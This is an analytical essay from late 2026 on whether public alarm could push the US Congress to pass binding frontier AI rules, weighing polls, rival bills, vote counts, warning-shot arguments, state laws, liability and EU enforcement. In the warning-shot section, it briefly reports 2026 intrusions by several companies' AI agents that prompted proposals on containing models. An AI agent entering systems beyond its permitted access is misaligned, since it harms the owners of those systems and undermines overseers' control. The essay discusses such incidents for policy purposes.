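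But a list that starts from laws can show only how often laws follow alarms, and predicting the effect of an alarm requires knowing how often alarms lead to laws. The two rates can be very different. Suppose a country has 200 technology scares in a century and passes ten major safety laws, nine of them after a scare. Then 90 per cent of the laws followed a scare, but only nine of the 200 scares, or 4.5 per cent, led to a law. These figures are invented, and the real ones are unknown because nobody keeps a register of scares that faded. The table's column on ready proposals also has the same weakness as Kingdon's framework, since drafts are easy to find once a law has passed.

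The FDA stopped thalidomide but had more trouble controlling psychiatric drugs. *Pockets of Weakness in Strong Institutions* follows American efforts to control these drugs between 1938 and 1982. Addiction, overuse and side effects harmed many patients and repeatedly caused concern, but officials and legislators found it hard to restrict prescribing, even though the FDA was among the most powerful regulators in the world. Kelsey could hold back thalidomide by asking for more data because the drug was not yet on sale. The FDA had far less leverage once millions of patients were taking a drug and their doctors regarded the choice to prescribe it as their own.

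Human cloning is a starker case, because hardly anyone defended it and no industry sold cloned children. After Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in February 1997, about nine in ten Americans told pollsters that cloning a person would be wrong. President Clinton barred federal funding for it within days. The House passed bans in 2001 and 2003, but the Senate passed neither, and the United States still has no federal statute against cloning a human being. Senators agreed on banning cloned babies but split over cloning embryos for medical research, and supporters of a ban on both would not accept a ban on cloned babies alone. Some states passed their own bans.

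## What it would take for public opinion to force binding frontier AI rules

Congress might never pass frontier AI rules even if the public wants them, just as it never passed the cloning ban that nearly everyone wanted. The forecast that rising concern will force binding rules on developers rests on six premises. Opinion "forces" a rule only if politicians who would otherwise have blocked it let it through because they fear voters. A law that the largest developers had requested and the president already liked would not count, however popular it was.

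| Premise | What would count as meeting it | Met in early December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Concern stays salient | AI risk, polled separately from data centres, ranks among voters' top five issues for a year | No |
| Voters blame frontier models | Most people who want rules name the developers of the largest models as the problem | Little sign of it |
| A ready bill exists | A full text has sponsors in both parties and enough support for a committee vote | Partly |
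| The parties compete on it | Leaders of each party accuse the other of being too lax | Only among Democrats |
| Industry is divided | A large developer lobbies for federal duties that leave stricter state laws in place | Partly |
| The bill clears every veto point | It becomes law | No |

Suppose each of the six premises has a 70 per cent chance of holding if the earlier ones hold. The chance that all six hold is then 0.7⁶, or about 12 per cent. At 90 per cent each, it is 53 per cent. These probabilities are invented, but they show that six plausible premises can be unlikely to all hold. The calculation understates the chance of a law passing if one can pass without all six. The Take It Down Act, for example, passed although few voters ranked deepfakes among their main concerns.

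### Concern and its target

National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026) cites an October survey in which 66 per cent of registered voters wanted more AI regulation, but other polls that month put AI near the bottom of voters' priorities. AI may remain a low priority, since the article predicts that attention will shift quickly to the 2028 presidential race. A Republican senator who fears losing his seat would probably worry about prices before AI.

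Voters also don't clearly blame frontier models. In his November letter, Hickenlooper describes young people worried about jobs, families worried about energy bills and farmers worried about water, but attributes warnings of a catastrophic incident to AI experts. Politicians could still turn general anger at technology companies into a frontier bill, and some have reason to try. NDTV Profit reports that dozens of Democrats won on anti-tech platforms, and quotes Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia raising the risk of human extinction after his victory. But those politicians could also satisfy angry voters with a data-centre bill, which is easier to pass.

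### Many bills and no agreed text

On 19 November, the day Trahan outlined her rewrite of the FRONTIER Act, two Democrats and a Republican published an outline of a rival bill, the SAFE AI Act. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, the bill would require safety plans and incident reports, let states set stricter rules, and allow officials to stop a dangerous model in an emergency. Crowell & Moring notes that Mark Warner has a different proposal with the same name. Maria Cantwell, who is likely to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, has published six principles, including independent audits before release.

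Rival drafts can split the votes a bill needs, so it may be premature to call any of these bills ready. National Law Review reports that Democrats disagree about licensing, liability, taxes and a bank-style federal charter for AI companies. They also disagree about whom to work with. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that after Trahan and Obernolte published their June draft, the leaders of the House Democrats' AI commission said it "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". Still, the FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November.

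### Competition between parties and companies

So far, Democrats have competed over AI mainly with one another. Van Hollen promised mandatory independent evaluations and legal liability for developers (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). Schumer's spokeswoman promised "comprehensive legislation" (WFTV, *Senator proposes select committee on AI*). Hickenlooper calls the next two years an "audition" and wants Democrats to become the party Americans trust on AI.

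If Democrats succeed in this, they could lose the Republican votes they need, as Jacobson and colleagues' work on the states suggests. A party that wants a campaign issue for 2028 may also gain more from a presidential veto than from a compromise. But not all Republicans have left the issue to Democrats. In September, Ted Cruz called the risks "scary stuff" on television, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*.

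The industry's division is clearer, since companies and investors funded both sides in the midterms. But this division has mostly produced mild laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills up to June 2026, finds that the strictest bills failed and that modest ones reflecting existing industry practice passed.

### The votes in the new Congress

Democrats won their 260th House seat on 3 December, when a recount in southern Minnesota confirmed Jake Johnson's victory by 317 votes (CBS News, *After recount, Democrat Jake Johnson flips Minnesota House seat in major upset*). Republicans had 173 seats. Two Louisiana districts were due to hold run-offs on 12 December (Yoon, 2026, *Democrats win 260th House seat with another upset victory*). The Senate will divide 56 to 44.

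| Hurdle | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed | Share of Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 260 | 0 | – |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 | 9% |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 260 | 30 | 17% |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 | 25% |

Winning both Louisiana seats would reduce the 30 to 28. The table assumes that every member attends and every Democrat votes yes. On the last three hurdles, each Democrat who votes no adds one to the number of Republicans needed. Some Democrats might vote no. Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat whom Leading the Future backed with nearly $600,000, says federal legislation must preserve American innovation and competitiveness.

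It looks possible that four Republican senators would vote to end debate. Josh Hawley has co-written a frontier AI bill, and Ted Cruz says he hopes for common ground on catastrophic risk. Overriding a veto would be much harder, especially in the Senate, where a quarter of Republicans would have to vote against their own president. In the House, the new AI safety caucus started with only eight Republicans, including its co-chair.

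In January 2021, Congress overrode Trump's veto of the defence bill that created the White House AI office, the only override of his first term. Trump had objected to parts of the bill unrelated to AI, and Congress was unwilling to go without a defence bill. Supporters of frontier AI rules might do best to attach them to legislation that both parties think they have to pass.

A deal with Trump would avoid the need to override a veto. Before the election, he said he would become "Mr. Veto" if Democrats won Congress, but that they would probably make deals at some point, according to NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026). He would probably want any AI bill to override state AI laws. That was on the list of what the White House wanted in a bill he could sign, which it sent to Congress in March 2026, according to FedScoop's *White House gives Congress its AI policy wishlist in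 new legislative framework*. Most Democratic proposals would let states go further than the federal rules, so a bill that met this demand could lose Democratic votes.

Controlling the Senate has also not been enough to pass AI laws before. Hickok and Rotenberg point out that when Schumer was last majority leader, bills on deceptive AI in elections, high-risk systems and personal data all failed despite support from both parties.

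### Whether a warning shot would be enough

People who work on AI risk use "warning shot" for an accident serious enough to show the danger but limited enough to leave time to respond. In a 2021 report on power-seeking AI, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith listed such failures among the things that might lead people to correct course. Lawyers have made narrower forecasts about legislation. Comprehensive legislation may remain out of reach without a major incident, according to National Law Review, and WilmerHale suggests that a high-profile cyberattack using AI could speed up federal and state lawmaking.

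Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI catastrophe, argued in 2022 that warning shots probably wouldn't change much. His main example was COVID-19, which had not even led governments to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous. Trump ordered a halt to federal funding for some of this research in May 2025, but that was five years after the pandemic began, and a later president could reverse the order.

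The intrusions by OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Meta's agents in 2026 are the best test so far. They clearly helped to put AI safety on the policy agenda. MeriTalk's *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* reports that Senator Ben Ray Luján cited them when he asked for a select committee and wrote that the danger was "no longer a theoretical concern". They also affected the content of proposals. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing models to the bill and hold a committee vote in September.

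However, the activity that followed the accidents also had other causes. According to the Hindustan Times article, concern in Congress rose in the second week of September, about seven weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, because of a viral warning from a researcher leaving Anthropic. Some of the ideas were also older. Nathaniel Moran had already introduced a bill that would make developers report dangerous incidents within seven days, as the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* describes.

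None of this had produced a binding federal rule by early December. Believers in the warning-shot thesis can reply that it is too early to judge, since the emergency-planning rule that followed Three Mile Island took 17 months, or that the incidents were too small, because nobody died. Both replies are reasonable, but together they could excuse almost any failure of the thesis. To make it testable, its believers could set a threshold in advance, such as ten deaths or $1 billion in damage from an AI system, and predict a binding federal law within 18 months of its being crossed.

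Even if that prediction came true, an accident bad enough to turn 11 Republican senators against their president might already have done much of the harm the rules were meant to prevent.

### How alarm could misfire

Alarm can lead to laws that target something other than frontier safety. In November 2026, House leaders from both parties supported using the annual defence bill to limit chip sales to China. Lau and colleagues trace part of the momentum to a scandal over reports that Chinese intelligence had targeted the head of the chip-maker Nvidia. Such limits might slow Chinese developers, but they would not require American developers to test their models or report incidents.

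A law drafted in a hurry could also define its target badly. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would pause advanced development until a new agency exists. Its definition of superintelligence includes the ability to speed up AI research and to enter secured systems without permission, both of which current systems already do to some extent. The ban could cover products already on sale if meeting a few such criteria were enough, but developers could argue that their systems fell short if they had to meet all of them.

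Officials might also respond in secret. In spring 2026 the administration considered making developers obtain government clearance before releasing some frontier models, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. Trump instead signed a voluntary order in June that relies on a classified test. Secrecy can keep useful details from attackers, but it also prevents voters from seeing whether officials are too lenient or favouring one company.

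Finally, after an accident, legislators might accept preemption in return for weak federal duties because no other bill is ready. CNA's *US House lawmakers release draft bill to prohibit state AI rules* reports that the June draft would have stopped states from requiring tests before a model's release. LawAI argued that Congress should not pass that draft, but that a similar bill with narrower preemption and stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step. The FRONTIER Act is narrower, but Fathom (2026), which supports it, wants government to be able to make companies fix gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

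Delay may give people who want strict rules more bargaining power. In Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands* (2026), the lawyer Andy Jung says that preemption gets harder the longer Congress waits, because states keep passing laws. Companies might then offer more in return for a single national standard. Until Congress acts, however, the most capable models remain under the states' milder rules.

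### Routes that avoid Congress

The states are the most promising alternative, and the one American voters can most easily influence. Democrats gained full control of six more states in the midterms, and only states under full Democratic control have passed frontier laws. One strict law in a large state could affect a developer's practices everywhere, because few companies would give up that market or run a separate safety programme for it. Democrats will also hold 29 attorney general offices, but the new attorneys general mostly promised action on consumer protection and prices, according to WilmerHale, so they may not spend much time on frontier safety.

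Lawsuits need no new statute, since people can already sue developers under state law. In principle, a company that must pay for the harm it causes will spend on prevention whenever

B < p × L

where B is the cost of a precaution, L is the harm and p is the amount by which the precaution lowers its probability. If a $5 million test cuts the chance of a $10 billion disaster by 0.1 percentage points, it saves $10 million on average and is worth buying. This reasoning fails for the worst disasters, because a company cannot pay more than it has. A developer worth $500 billion that caused $5 trillion of damage would cover at most a tenth of it, and would have too little reason to prevent the rest. Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make developers liable when their systems do things that would be illegal for a person, but that would take a vote in Congress.

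Insurers could require audits or charge careless developers more, but they will do so only if courts are likely to hold developers liable and if insurers can estimate the risk. In late 2025 some large American insurers instead asked regulators to let them exclude AI claims from ordinary business policies. The audits that Illinois will require from 2028 might give insurers better information.

The president can use government purchasing to influence companies that want federal contracts, but he can use it to loosen restrictions as well as tighten them. In spring 2026, the administration considered rules to limit companies' efforts to block government use of their models, according to National Law Review.

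The European Commission has the strongest powers over developers. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, or $1.5 billion for a company with a turnover of $50 billion, compared with $1 million for a violation of California's law. Its enforcement could change how American companies test models for all their customers. But American voters have no say in whether the Commission acts, and the American government can threaten trade retaliation if it does.

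### Signs to watch in 2027

National Law Review expects hearings and targeted measures in the new Congress, and gives bills on children's online safety and chip exports the best chance of passing. It says presidential vetoes, the 60-vote rule and Democratic disagreements could keep many other proposals from becoming law before the 2028 elections. WilmerHale expects a surge of federal and state bills but no broad federal preemption. Neither gives probabilities. Firms that sell compliance advice have a reason to predict new rules, which makes the doubts about a comprehensive law more credible.

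The signs below concern the odds of binding rules on frontier developers.

| What to watch | Would raise the odds | Would lower the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Polls that ask about AI separately from data centres | AI risk reaches the top five issues and stays there | AI falls further as the presidential primaries approach |
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte accepts Trahan's changes | Trahan proceeds with Democrats alone |
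| Senate Republicans | At least four co-sponsor the same frontier bill | Each supports a different bill |
| Super Intelligence Force report, due about the start of February | It asks Congress for new legal powers | It recommends only voluntary measures |
| Next annual defence bill | Both chambers' versions include duties for developers | It covers only chips and military use |
| State laws | A state requires outside evaluation before release, despite developers' objections | A court strikes down a state frontier law |
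| EU enforcement | The Commission fines a frontier developer or orders changes to a model | It drops a case under American pressure |
| New incidents | An AI system causes deaths and nobody disputes the cause | Further intrusions lead only to hearings |

Republican co-sponsors in the Senate are probably the most informative sign. Democratic leaders risk little by promising binding rules while Trump can veto their bills, but a Republican who co-sponsors such rules risks conflict with the White House. Four Republican co-sponsors would make a vote on a frontier AI bill likely, and eleven would make Trump's opposition much less important.
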